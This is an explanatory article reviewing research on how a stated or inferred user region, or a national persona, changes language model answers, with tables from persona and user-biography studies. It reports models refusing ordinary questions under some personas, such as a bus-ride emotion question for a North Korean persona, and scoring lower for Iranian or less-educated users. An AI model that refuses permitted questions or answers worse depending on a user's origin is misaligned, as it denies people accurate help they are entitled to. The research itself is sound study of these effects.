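# Do assumptions about a speaker's region change language model judgments?

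## What a regional assumption is and how it reaches a model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A regional assumption is any premise about where a person comes from that affects what the model produces. The user may state the country, the company behind the chatbot may supply it, or the model may infer it from a name or a spelling. Researchers study these assumptions by changing the region in a prompt (the text the model receives) and comparing the outputs.

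Suppose a user in Canada and a user in India both ask how many bones an adult human has. The model should tell both of them 206, and a wrong answer or a refusal for either user would be a fault. If they ask which number to call in an emergency, the replies should differ, because the number is 911 in Canada and 112 in India.

The emergency number is an example of a warranted difference, a change in the output that the region justifies because the correct answer, or its probability, depends on it. Similarly, a doctor has reason to consider malaria sooner for a patient who lives where it is common. A wrong bone count for one of the users would be a speaker effect, a change that the person's region causes even though the question and its correct answer stay the same. Both terms apply to any judgment, meaning any output that someone can score or compare, such as an answer, a rating, a diagnosis,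 a recommendation or a refusal.

Some questions fall between the two. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) begins with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user, for whom a football is brown; a British user who writes "colour" probably means a black and white ball. A model can guess which ball the user means, or it can describe both. Jin and colleagues consider culture-specific answers of this kind a good use of the guess, but consider it a bad use when a model writes a worse essay for someone whose request is in a non-standard variety of English. In both cases the model infers a background from the wording and adjusts its reply, so judging the practice requires looking at what changed in the reply.

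### Whose region it is

A single request can involve several regions. A user in Berlin might ask a chatbot to play a schoolteacher from Zambia and grade an essay by a student from Peru about the economy of Mongolia. This request involves the regions of the user (Germany), the character (Zambia), the author of the judged text (Peru) and the subject matter (Mongolia). "Speaker" here means the user, the character or the author, depending on whose region is at issue, so Mongolia is not a speaker's region in this example.

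*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between character and user by whether the persona, the description of a person in the prompt, belongs to the model (role-playing) or to the user (personalization). (From here on, "persona" means only a role that the model is told to adopt.) The difference changes what counts as a good reply. A user from Zambia who asks about chemistry wants correct chemistry, while someone who asks the model to play a Zambian teenager may want a believable teenager who makes mistakes.

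If the Peruvian student's essay gets a low grade, the cause could be the persona, the student's nationality, or the model's limited knowledge of Mongolia. An experiment that changes only the student's country tests only the second cause. The user's region and the subject's region are especially easy to confuse because people often ask about the place where they live. The question "What is the minimum wage?" doesn't specify a country, so the model relies on the user's location. Without a location, the model has to use the facts or laws of a default country.

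Even a user's own region can mean more than one place. *GraphProfiler* (2026), which describes a method for inferring personal attributes from a user's data, instructs a model to report only where the user lives now. Its rules exclude a birthplace, a travel destination, a country mentioned in political discussion and the home of a sports team, unless something ties the place to the user's current daily life. Current location is the right criterion for choosing an emergency number, but not for guessing which spelling a person learned at school.

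### How region gets into the prompt

A region cue is anything in the prompt that indicates a region. The plainest cue is a user stating their country, as in "I live in Ghana." A biography gives the same fact along with many others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put short first-person biographies before multiple-choice questions without changing the questions. They deliberately did not tell the model whether to take the biography into account.

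Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's memory feature comes close to that set-up because it carries personal details from one chat into the next. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes) among the possible sources. ChatGPT may also draw on the account name, and on a remembered location when it searches for restaurants. A user who mentioned Ghana once, months ago, may therefore give the model a region cue without typing one in the current chat.

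Developers can also add a location, usually in the system prompt. This is a block of instructions that comes before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, used a system prompt that began "You are a helpful assistant for a user in", followed by a country. In another version, they put a short user profile with one location line above the request.

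The large companies have information about users' locations. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini always collects location data, by default a general area derived from the device's internet address or from the home or work address in the user's account, so that it can answer prompts such as "What's the weather?" OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) gives security and more accurate responses as reasons for working out a user's general area. According to Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?*, Claude may work out a user's city or region from the internet address for features such as web search. Users can switch this off, but not the company's separate use of a rough location to enforce its terms, prevent abuse and show the features available in their region. How much of the location data these companies collect reaches the prompt in an ordinary chat is a separate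 question.

Other cues are indirect. A name, a dialect, or a choice between "tube" and "metro" may suggest a country but doesn't prove it. As Jin and colleagues concede, a person can write British English while living in an American culture, or use either variety while belonging to neither culture. The language of the prompt is also an indirect cue, and a coarse one, because Spanish could point to any of about twenty countries. A model may also be less accurate about the same fact in one language than in another, and this language effect would appear even if the user's country had no influence.

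Cues can also remain in a chat after a user tries to remove them. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) reproduces a chat in which a user told Gemini that they were in Paris, asked some questions about the area, and then deleted the messages that named the city. The remaining replies still mentioned the Seine and the Louvre. When the user asked for a job application paragraph that included a preferred city, Gemini named Paris. *Tailored to you* (2026) uses the term "second-order personalising" for a model adjusting to something it has inferred about the user, rather than something the user supplied. Inferred assumptions are harder to notice and correct because no single line of the chat contains them.

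### Why a cue can change the output

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given all the tokens so far. This is written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where the bar means "given". *Out of One, Many* (2022) gives the example that after "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is unlikely, while the reverse is true after "Can you eat". The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Calculating probabilities from the preceding text in this way is called conditioning, and it applies to the whole prompt. Col and Chan therefore write the probability of a reply as P(y | x, c), where y is the reply, x the request and c the location. Nothing in the procedure itself excludes c, though training can teach a model to give it almost no weight when the request has nothing to do with geography.

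The direction a place name pushes a model's output depends on the text the model learned from. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) notes that this text comes from many authors who contradict one another, though each document is mostly consistent. To predict the rest of a document well, a model has to infer what kind of author wrote it. Andreas illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both. A small neural network trained on 10,000 of their articles, without author labels. By the fifth token of a new article, its internal state indicated the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type of author, 89% of the statements it produced matched that type's beliefs.

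In training text, place names tend to appear alongside particular topics. Some countries come up mostly in connection with wars or tourism, others with universities and software. The opinions writers express also vary by place, as do the levels of schooling they mention or display. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing systems, observes that when a model plays a member of a demographic group, it draws on "statistical stereotypes" from its training. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), an earlier survey, found that models continue a text in keeping with its personality and politics even without instructions to do so. A country named in the prompt could similarly make a model more likely to produce local references, certain opinions, or even the kinds of mistakes that the training text associates with people who had little schooling.

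All of this makes a speaker effect possible, but its size and direction have to be measured. Companies also train their chatbots further on instructions and human ratings, which may weaken or strengthen such associations.

### The paired test

A paired test compares a model's outputs for two prompts that differ only in the region cue. The tester puts each question to the model twice, once with region A and once with region B, scores both replies, and averages the differences over n questions:

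effect(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ [score(question, region A) − score(question, region B)]

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions under each of two assumed regions, A and B. It gets 80 right under both, 6 only under A, 2 only under B, and 12 under neither. Its accuracy is 86% for A and 82% for B, so the effect is 4 percentage points. The 92 questions with the same result under both regions don't contribute to the effect.

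Reusing the questions also makes the estimate more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares two models to students. If one scores 50% on this year's exam and the other 60% on last year's, last year's exam may simply have been easier. The same gap means more if both took the same exam. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to stray by chance, from the spread of the question-by-question differences between two models. The same method works for two prompts. In the invented example, the standard error is 2.8 points, whereas treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give 5.2. Even with the smaller figure, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points, so the 4-point gap could be chance. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would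 run from about 2.3 to 5.7.

Many studies add a blind condition, in which the prompt gives no region or source. If the scores for two regions or sources differ, the blind score helps to show whether one rose or the other fell. This baseline is imperfect because deleting a biography also makes the prompt shorter and less personal. Col and Chan therefore ran two controls, one with no location and one that kept the profile but filled in "Unknown".

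The formula can give an average of zero even when a region raises scores on half the questions and lowers them on the other half. Free text has no score to subtract, so Jin and colleagues rate how similar the two replies are on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tighten the threshold for significance when comparing many backgrounds, since 20 countries make 190 pairs and some will differ by chance. The prompts may also differ in more than region. Changing a name from Emily to Fatima may change the apparent religion too, and rewriting a question in dialect can change its meaning.

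A model can also give different replies to the same prompt by chance. Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, but its replies can still differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero on an open model from the Qwen family. The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences came from the load on the server. The number of requests that a server handles together affects the order in which it adds up rounded numbers, and tiny differences in the sums can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

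A tester who runs each prompt once may therefore mistake random variation between runs for an effect of region. Asking every question several times under each region and averaging the results reduces this risk. Miller shows that K runs per question divide the random part of the variance by K but don't change the part that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's worked example, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, since this changes the behavior under study and can even increase the variance that remains.

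### Two meanings of regional knowledge

"Knowledge differs between regions" can mean that a model has learned less about some places than about others. A model whose training text contained little about Zambian local government will answer questions on it badly, whether the user is in Lusaka or London. This knowledge effect depends on the subject of the question. The phrase can also mean that people from different places know different things. Most adults in Zambia could probably name more Zambian towns, and fewer Norwegian ones, than most adults in Norway could. A survey could check this, and the result would not depend on what any model has learned.

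A model can represent both what is true and what a particular person would say. Andreas gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model correctly continued that they would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect.

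A model should answer a factual question with what is true, wherever the user is from. A person in Zambia who asks for the boiling point of ethanol is asking for the true value, not what people in Zambia tend to believe it is. If accuracy on such a question drops when the user's country changes, the model's knowledge of Zambia cannot be the reason, because the question is not about Zambia. When a question is about Zambia, the user's country and the model's knowledge of Zambia can both affect accuracy. Separating the two effects requires a test that independently varies the user's country and the country the question is about.

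Giving a model a persona makes the request ambiguous. "You are a person from Zambia. What is the boiling point of ethanol?" could be a request for the correct answer in a Zambian voice, or for a typical Zambian's answer, which may well be "I don't know", as it would be in most countries. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) lists "character hallucination" among the failures of role-playing, meaning that a model displays knowledge or behavior that does not fit its character. By that standard, a correct answer is an error if the character would not know it. A wrong answer from a persona is therefore hard to interpret unless the prompt specified which kind of answer to give and there is evidence of what people in that country know.

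## Asking a model to answer as a person from a given country

A persona that has nothing to do with a question can still change whether a model gets it right. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Bias Runs Deep* with 19 personas, such as "a physically-disabled person" and "a lifelong Democrat". They tested all 19 on the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 and 12 personas on three other models (the November 2023 version, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2), putting each persona in the system prompt. Each model answered questions from 24 datasets, which ranged from college chemistry and law to short programming tasks. These models are long out of date, but later studies of national personas reused the design and even the prompts.

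None of the 19 personas came from a named country. The closest were "an African person" and "an Asian person", which the study classed as races. Their accuracy dropped less than that of many other personas. In the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, the African persona scored significantly below a plain "human" persona on 4 of the 24 datasets, and the Asian persona's worst drops were just under 20%. The physically disabled persona scored significantly lower on at least 20 datasets, by more than 35% on average. These are relative drops, so a fall from 60% to 39% accuracy counts as 35%.

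Some of the errors were refusals. On one physics question, the model answering as a religious person replied that its life centered on faith and that it lacked the knowledge to answer. Abstentions like this made up 58% of the physically disabled persona's errors, but less than 11% for the race, gender and political personas. In the remaining errors, the model worked through the problem and reached a wrong answer without mentioning the identity. To isolate these errors, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions that both had tried to answer. In college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona still scored 39% below the Obama supporter persona. A user who saw only one of these wrong answers could not tell that the persona had contributed to it.

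ChatGPT-3.5 rejected the stereotypes when Gupta and colleagues asked about them directly, for instance whether disability affects mathematical skill. They also told the model in the prompt not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the role as being as competent as any human. These instructions did little to help, and the last one widened one of the gaps. Adding expertise to the role worked, as in "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, but developers can do this only if they know the subject in advance.

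The fixes may have failed partly because they conflicted with the persona prompt. One of the three prompts in the study included the sentence "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." If a model associates a persona with being bad at chemistry, answering badly follows this instruction. Gupta and colleagues argue that there was no justifiable reason for any of their personas to score lower on any of the datasets. That argument is strong for a comparison between a disabled and an able-bodied person, but weaker for one between two countries with different school systems.

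GPT-4-Turbo showed significant drops for 42% of the personas tested, the June version of ChatGPT-3.5 for 80%, and the November version for 100%. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) tested 162 personas, a few of them names tied to places, such as "Fatima from Arabia", and used 30 wordings of "a helpful assistant" as a control. Across seven models, scores varied more between the personas than between the wordings, so the differences were larger than rewording alone would produce. The gap between the best and worst persona, averaged over three question sets, was 20.8 percentage points in GPT-3.5 and 4.6 in GPT-4. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, personas with more education scored higher, as one would expect if the models were imitating the characters' knowledge.

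### National personas and views of other countries

In *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2024) used three prompts from Gupta and colleagues to assign personas of 193 nationalities to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. They then asked the models which nation came to mind for each of 516 adjectives, 316 positive ("peaceful") and 200 negative ("inhospitable and warlike"). They used the persona "a person" as a baseline.

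All four models most often named countries in the United Nations group "Western European and other States", which includes the United States. These countries made up 39% to 52% of answers. Giving a model a national persona shifted its answers toward the persona's own region. Eastern European personas named Eastern European countries about 45% of the time, compared with about 10% across all personas. Personas tended to apply negative adjectives to countries in well-known conflicts with their own. The Indian persona was most negative about Pakistan, and the Russian persona about Ukraine.

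The adjective test has no right answers, so Kamruzzaman and Kim also gave the personas questions from two opinion surveys, by Pew and Gallup, and ran each one 100 times per model. In Pew's survey, 57% of Canadians had a favorable view of the United States, while the Canadian persona gave a favorable answer 99.9% of the time. In the adjective test, only 32% of the adjectives the Canadian persona associated with the United States were positive. The persona was much more favorable than real Canadians in one format and apparently less favorable in the other, so neither figure can be taken as the model's estimate of Canadian opinion.

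Near-unanimous answers can be reasonable as guesses about an individual. If 57% of Canadians are favorable, "favorable" is the best guess about any one of them, and a model that always makes the best guess will give that answer in every run. But those answers greatly overstate the share of Canadians who are favorable. The Hungarian persona's answers are hard to defend either as guesses about an individual or as a picture of the population, because the persona was favorable 99.6% of the time and 44% of Hungarians were favorable.

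The models did better at ranking countries, at least from an American point of view. The rank correlation between the American persona's ratings of ten countries and Gallup's results was between 0.80 and 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. For ten other nations' views of the United States, the correlation ranged from 0.69 in Llama 3.1 to −0.06 in GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure means little because nine of its ten personas were favorable every time and the tenth was favorable 99.7% of the time. A persona can also move answers toward the human figures without reaching them. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), models told they were from China gave survey answers less like those of American participants and more like those of Chinese participants.

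### Emotions in 16 countries

*From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) asked models about emotions instead of opinions. GPT-4o-mini and small versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral answered as people of 110 nationalities, naming the main emotion they would feel at each of 7,665 events. The events came from ISEAR, a survey in which about 3,000 people from 16 countries described events that had made them feel joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. For "After a big fight with my parents", Gemma answered anger as an American and sadness as a Zambian.

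The paired prompts differed only in the persona's country, and the answers showed clear regional patterns. The models named shame more often for Asia-Pacific personas, and fear and joy more often for African ones. Llama 3.2 refused 6.0% of the prompts with Asia-Pacific personas and 3.3% of those with Latin American personas, while GPT-4o-mini never refused. For example, Llama 3.2 refused to name a feeling about getting into a crowded bus when asked to answer as a North Korean.

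A model's refusal to discuss a bus ride for one nationality is a speaker effect however it is interpreted, but a change in the emotion it names may not be, since Zambians and Americans may really react differently to a family quarrel. The researchers therefore limited the models to the seven ISEAR emotions and checked each answer against the emotion the survey respondent had reported. Averaged over the four models, accuracy ranged by country from 85% to 98% for joy and from 75% to 95% for sadness. For anger, accuracy ranged from 33% for Sweden to 66% for Malawi, and for shame, from 20% for Australia and the United States to 65% for Malawi.

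Respondents in each country described their own experiences, and some events are easier to label than others, so the results don't show that the models understand Malawians better than Swedes. To separate the effect of the persona from that of the event, researchers would need to give the Swedish events to a model with a Malawian persona and to a model with no persona. The "correct" answer is also one person's reaction, which may not be typical of the country.

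The models' explanations suggest that they relied on general ideas about each culture. Llama 3.2, answering as an Indian who had argued with a spouse about a new house, chose frustration and explained that heated discussions were to be expected in India because of family expectations around marriage. Kamruzzaman and colleagues object that this presents conflict as normal for a whole country. Their accuracy figures can show whether such an answer matches what a respondent felt, but judging the generalization would require data on how often Indian couples argue about houses.

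### Playing a patriot

In those studies, the model had to guess the character's views, but Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) specified them in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*. They collected 109 historical events, each involving two of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union), and paired a neutral description of each event with two opposing national accounts. The model had to decide which account was correct, or answer that both were equally correct or both misleading. In one version, the prompt also included "You are a Chinese patriot" and an instruction to answer from the Chinese perspective.

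The table gives the results for the 14 events between the United States and China, with three runs per event. The remaining answers without a persona rated the two accounts equally.

| Model | American account, no persona | Chinese account, no persona | Chinese account, as a Chinese patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 19.0% | 95.2% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71.4% | 14.3% | 100.0% |
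| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31.0% | 21.4% | 92.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 23.8% | 92.9% |

The prompt asked for a partisan answer and the models gave one, though Salnikov and colleagues describe the change as a dramatic increase in bias. When they combined the patriot persona with a request for an unbiased answer, the Chinese share was still between 86% and 100%. The experiment shows that one sentence can easily override a model's usual choice. It doesn't show how the models would portray ordinary Chinese people, since a patriot is a particular kind of citizen. It also doesn't measure agreement with Chinese public opinion, because the researchers wrote the national accounts themselves, partly with help from language models.

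The prompt still asked which account was "correct", and the model returned its choice in a data field named "correct_position". Anyone who read that field without the prompt would mistake a character's opinion for the model's own assessment of the facts.

### "What is true?" and "What would you say?"

Most of these tests don't make clear whether the model should give the right answer or the character's answer. Suppose a survey found that 30% of adults in some country knew the boiling point of ethanol. A model that plays an adult from that country and answers the question 100 times should be right every time if its task is to state the truth, but only about 30 times if its task is to imitate the population. Ten correct answers would be too few for either task, while 60 would be too few for stating the truth and too many for imitating the population. Without the survey, nobody could tell whether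 10 or 60 was closer to a realistic portrayal.

An instruction to "mirror the knowledge" of a Zambian doesn't specify how much knowledge the model should assume Zambians have, or how closely its answer should reflect that assumption. A tester can remove some of this ambiguity by asking for the correct value in the character's voice, or by asking what percentage of adults in the country would know it. The percentage is a prediction that the tester can check against a survey.

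Recent work suggests that current models tend to show too much knowledge when they imitate people. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared Norwegian fifth-graders with five models playing one. The children answered 69% of the questions correctly on average, and the models 96% to 97%, with GPT-5.4 scoring highest. Random guessing would have yielded 38%. The persona had little visible effect on which questions the models could answer.

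A model playing a character can also deny knowledge that still affects its answers. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 with a prompt saying that their character had never heard of a particular real item. In 96 questions to each version, the character never claimed to know the item, but its ratings still favored well-regarded real items over matched counterparts. Asking a persona whether it knows something is therefore a poor way to check whether that knowledge affects its judgments.

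Some models do leave out what their character couldn't know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes scenes in which a character hears a language they don't speak, or is too far away to hear a remark. In most replies, 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) used information the character didn't have, although most of these models could correctly identify what the character had perceived. Most of the six proprietary models left that information out. But these scenes specify exactly what the character missed, while a nationality doesn't specify which facts a person wouldn't know.

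These findings make it less plausible that a large drop in accuracy comes from the model imitating someone who knows less. If GPT-5.4 scores 97% when answering as a fifth-grader, a much lower score when answering as an adult from Zambia would probably not reflect a careful estimate of what Zambian adults know. It could still come from a stereotype, as the refusals in Gupta and colleagues' study apparently did.

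*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes a more explicit method. A supervising model would estimate the probability that someone with a given background knows a fact, and would let the character use the fact in that share of runs. In the ethanol example, it would allow the right answer in about 30 of 100 runs. The method would still need a good estimate for each country, but researchers could compare that estimate with a survey.

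### Personas and accuracy in newer models

Few studies have tested national personas on ordinary facts in recent models. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Manev asked Gemma 3, in English, what a typical German, Spaniard or Bulgarian would consider factual. Some questions had several valid answers, such as the nationality of a person with two citizenships. In eight of nine comparisons on these questions, the persona moved the model's answers closer to those it gave in the corresponding language. On ordinary facts, the persona changed almost nothing, with an average shift of 0.0034 on a scale from 0 (identical sets of answers) to 1 (no overlap).

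The same prompt had a large effect on cultural choices. In everyday scenarios that offered a local option and one typical of the English-speaking world, Gemma 3 picked the local option 33% of the time without a persona and 86% with one. So the persona mostly affected which of several acceptable answers the model chose. Manev tested one mid-sized model with German, Spanish and Bulgarian personas, and compared its answers with those it gave in other languages rather than with surveys of people from those countries.

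*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested ten demographic personas on questions about the Igbo, a people of southeastern Nigeria. The choice of persona changed the frontier models' scores by at most 0.8 points. GPT-4o mini scored 1.6 points higher on average with a persona, while three other models showed no significant change with any of them. One model that scored 93.2% without a persona lost five to six points with every persona, so the loss came from having a persona at all.

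Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found the same kind of disruption with irrelevant details. They gave nine open-weight models a name, such as Fatima or Gustavo, or a favorite color, and tested them on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Depending on the model, these details significantly changed the results on 14% to 59% of the tasks, and the largest drop was almost 30 points. These figures use the worst of the 12 names or 6 colors for each task, so a typical name would do less harm. A favorite color harmed the performance of Llama 3.1 70B as much as a name harmed that of the 8B version. A study of national personas therefore needs an irrelevant persona as a control. If "Your favorite color is green" lowers a model's score as much as "You are from Zambia", the drop probably has little to do with the country.

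The evidence on expert personas is mixed. In the same study, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that telling a model it was an expert in the subject helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra instructions interfere with recalling facts. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams chose their experts. Luz de Araujo and colleagues matched the expertise to each task or even each question, while Hu and colleagues used a fixed set of 12 personas. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found that the personas changed overall quality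 little and mainly affected how the answers read.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to protect accuracy by having the model answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. This made the two largest models, with at least 70 billion parameters, less sensitive to names and colors, but it generally hurt the smaller ones. It also tended to weaken the effect of details that should matter, such as education level, probably because the revised answer stayed close to the first. That helps a user who wants correct chemistry explained in a Zambian voice, but not a researcher trying to simulate what people in Zambia know.

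## Telling a model which country its user comes from

When a user mentions being from Iran, a chatbot's wrong answer can't be explained as a realistic portrayal, as it might be if the user had asked it to play an Iranian. Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran the best-known test of this, posting their results in June 2024 and presenting them at AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2026. MIT News, in *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (2026), reported that leading models do worse for people with weaker English, less schooling or origins outside the United States. The published scores support the claim about schooling much better than the claim about country.

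### Twelve biographies from three countries

The test used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B (a small open-weight model) received each question after a short first-person biography. The system prompt's only instruction was to pick one of the answer choices. The control condition had no biography. The researchers ran the whole test four times and reported correct answers as a share of all questions, so refusals lowered the score as much as wrong answers.

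Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared countries by adapting real biographies of young researchers from university websites, one each for the United States, Iran and China. They changed the names and institutions and made a male and a female version of each text. They found no suitable biographies of people with little schooling, so they had GPT-4 write some and then edited them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the male and female versions.

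| Model and questions | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high | China, high | US, low education | Iran, low | China, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 96.0 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 95.1 | 92.1 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 78.5 | 80.9 | 80.1 |
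| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 41.9 | 45.2 | 42.5 | 43.0 | 48.3 | 47.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 79.7 | 74.1 | 81.6 | 74.6 | 73.6 | 73.2 |

When the biographies described highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between countries. Claude's accuracy fell by about four points on both TruthfulQA and SciQ when the user was Iranian. When the user was Chinese, it rose by more than three points on TruthfulQA and hardly changed on SciQ. These results don't fit a general penalty for foreigners, which would have lowered the scores for Chinese users too.

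When the biography described a less educated user, all three models did worse on SciQ for every country. GPT-4's score fell by two to three points and Llama 3's by 13 to 15, with about the same drop for American, Iranian and Chinese users. Only Claude's drop varied widely by country, at about 4 points for the American user, 12 for the Chinese user and 16 for the Iranian. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's lowest score was for the less educated American, and Llama 3 scored five points higher for the less educated Iranian than for the American.

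The claim about users from outside the United States therefore rests mostly on one model. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) likewise summarize the result as one of the three models underperforming for these users. The choice of countries also limits the claim. In the longer version of their paper, Poole-Dayan and colleagues say they chose countries where they expected unequal treatment, partly because of patterns they had noticed when using these models. That is a sensible way to look for a problem, but it can't show how models treat foreigners in general. The researchers doubt that a user from Western Europe would see a drop as large as the one for Iranian users.

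### Country combined with education

Claude's SciQ scores show how the two traits can interact. Claude scored 95.1% for the educated American. Changing only the country to Iran lowered the score by 3.0 points, and lowering only the education level reduced it by 3.1. If the two effects simply added up, Claude would have scored 89% for the less educated Iranian, but it scored 80%. The contrast was even sharper for the Chinese biographies, where Claude scored slightly higher than for the American at the high education level and eight points lower at the low level.

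TruthfulQA gave the opposite result. Adding the separate effects of country and education predicts a score of 69% for the less educated Iranian, but Claude scored 73.6%. The gap between the American and the Iranian shrank from 5.6 points among educated users to about 1 point among less educated ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that low education compounds the effect of country, but in these biographies it does so only for Claude on science questions.

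Even there, the 12-point gap between the Iranian and American biographies could come from the country, the English, or both. The researchers produced the foreign versions of the less educated biographies by asking GPT-4 for a very similar text about a person from the new country, written realistically as that person "would say it in English". An Iranian biography made this way could contain the mistakes of someone who speaks little English, while the American one would not.

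A separate test of English proficiency has the same problem in reverse, because its speakers differ in country as well as in English. Its two less educated speakers both fish and fix old cars, but the native speaker is Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, and the non-native speaker is Alexei, from a Russian village, who writes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?"

Signs of social status can affect replies even when the country stays the same. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) describes a test in which four models wrote explanations for Indian and American students with different backgrounds. In both countries, all four models gave more complex explanations to students from high-income families than to those from low-income families. On one set of problems, GPT-4o-mini's explanations were 0.43 grade levels higher for high-income Indian students than for low-income ones. The simpler explanations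 were not necessarily wrong. But a study that described its American as a professor and its Indian as a farmer could easily mistake an effect of status for an effect of country.

### Two educated Americans, 22 points apart

In another experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of education. They wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, one pair for the United States and one for Iran. Llama 3 scored 67.4% on SciQ with the educated American from this set, compared with 89.1%, slightly above the control, with the educated American man from the country experiment.

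The model, the questions, the user's country and the broad level of education were the same, so the difference of almost 22 points must come from something else in the biographies. Refusals are unlikely to explain it, because Llama 3 refused only about 1% of questions across all educated American biographies. In the country experiment, by comparison, Llama 3's SciQ scores for the three countries differed by less than two points at either level of education.

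The direction of the country effect also changed. In the matched pairs, Llama 3 scored almost 10 points higher for the educated Iranian than for the educated American, but 8 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the less educated American. Claude's results also depended on the text. Its SciQ score for the less educated Iranian was 69.3% in this set and about 80% in the other. Its losses for educated Iranians were too small to be significant in this set. Several scores differed between the two kinds of biography by more than the country effects under discussion, although the differences didn't all go in one direction and the researchers report no systematic difference.

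The biographies in the country experiment also differed in more than country. One published example is Isabella Smith, a doctoral student in Washington with a degree from Princeton. Her Iranian counterpart, Farhad Rezaei, introduces himself as "an PhD student", and the Chinese one, Zihao Liu, is a research assistant with a master's degree. These details made the biographies realistic, but they meant that the experiment was not a strict paired test. The comparison between male and female versions was closer to one, since only the name changed. For the educated Iranian, changing the name lowered Claude's TruthfulQA score from 75.8% to 72.3%.

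Each country had only one text at each level of education. Asking 1,000 questions gives a precise score for that text, but a precise score for the country would require many texts. Irrelevant details can also change a score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, put phrases from real chats before TruthfulQA questions. Adding "I was born in 1985" changed Llama 3.3's accuracy by about two points.

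The way a conversation conveys a user's trait can also reverse the trait's effect. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares users aged 35 to 54 with older ones. On one dataset, the small difference between the groups was positive when users stated their age and negative when earlier messages conveyed it. A study of countries should therefore test several wordings for each country.

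### Refusals and mockery

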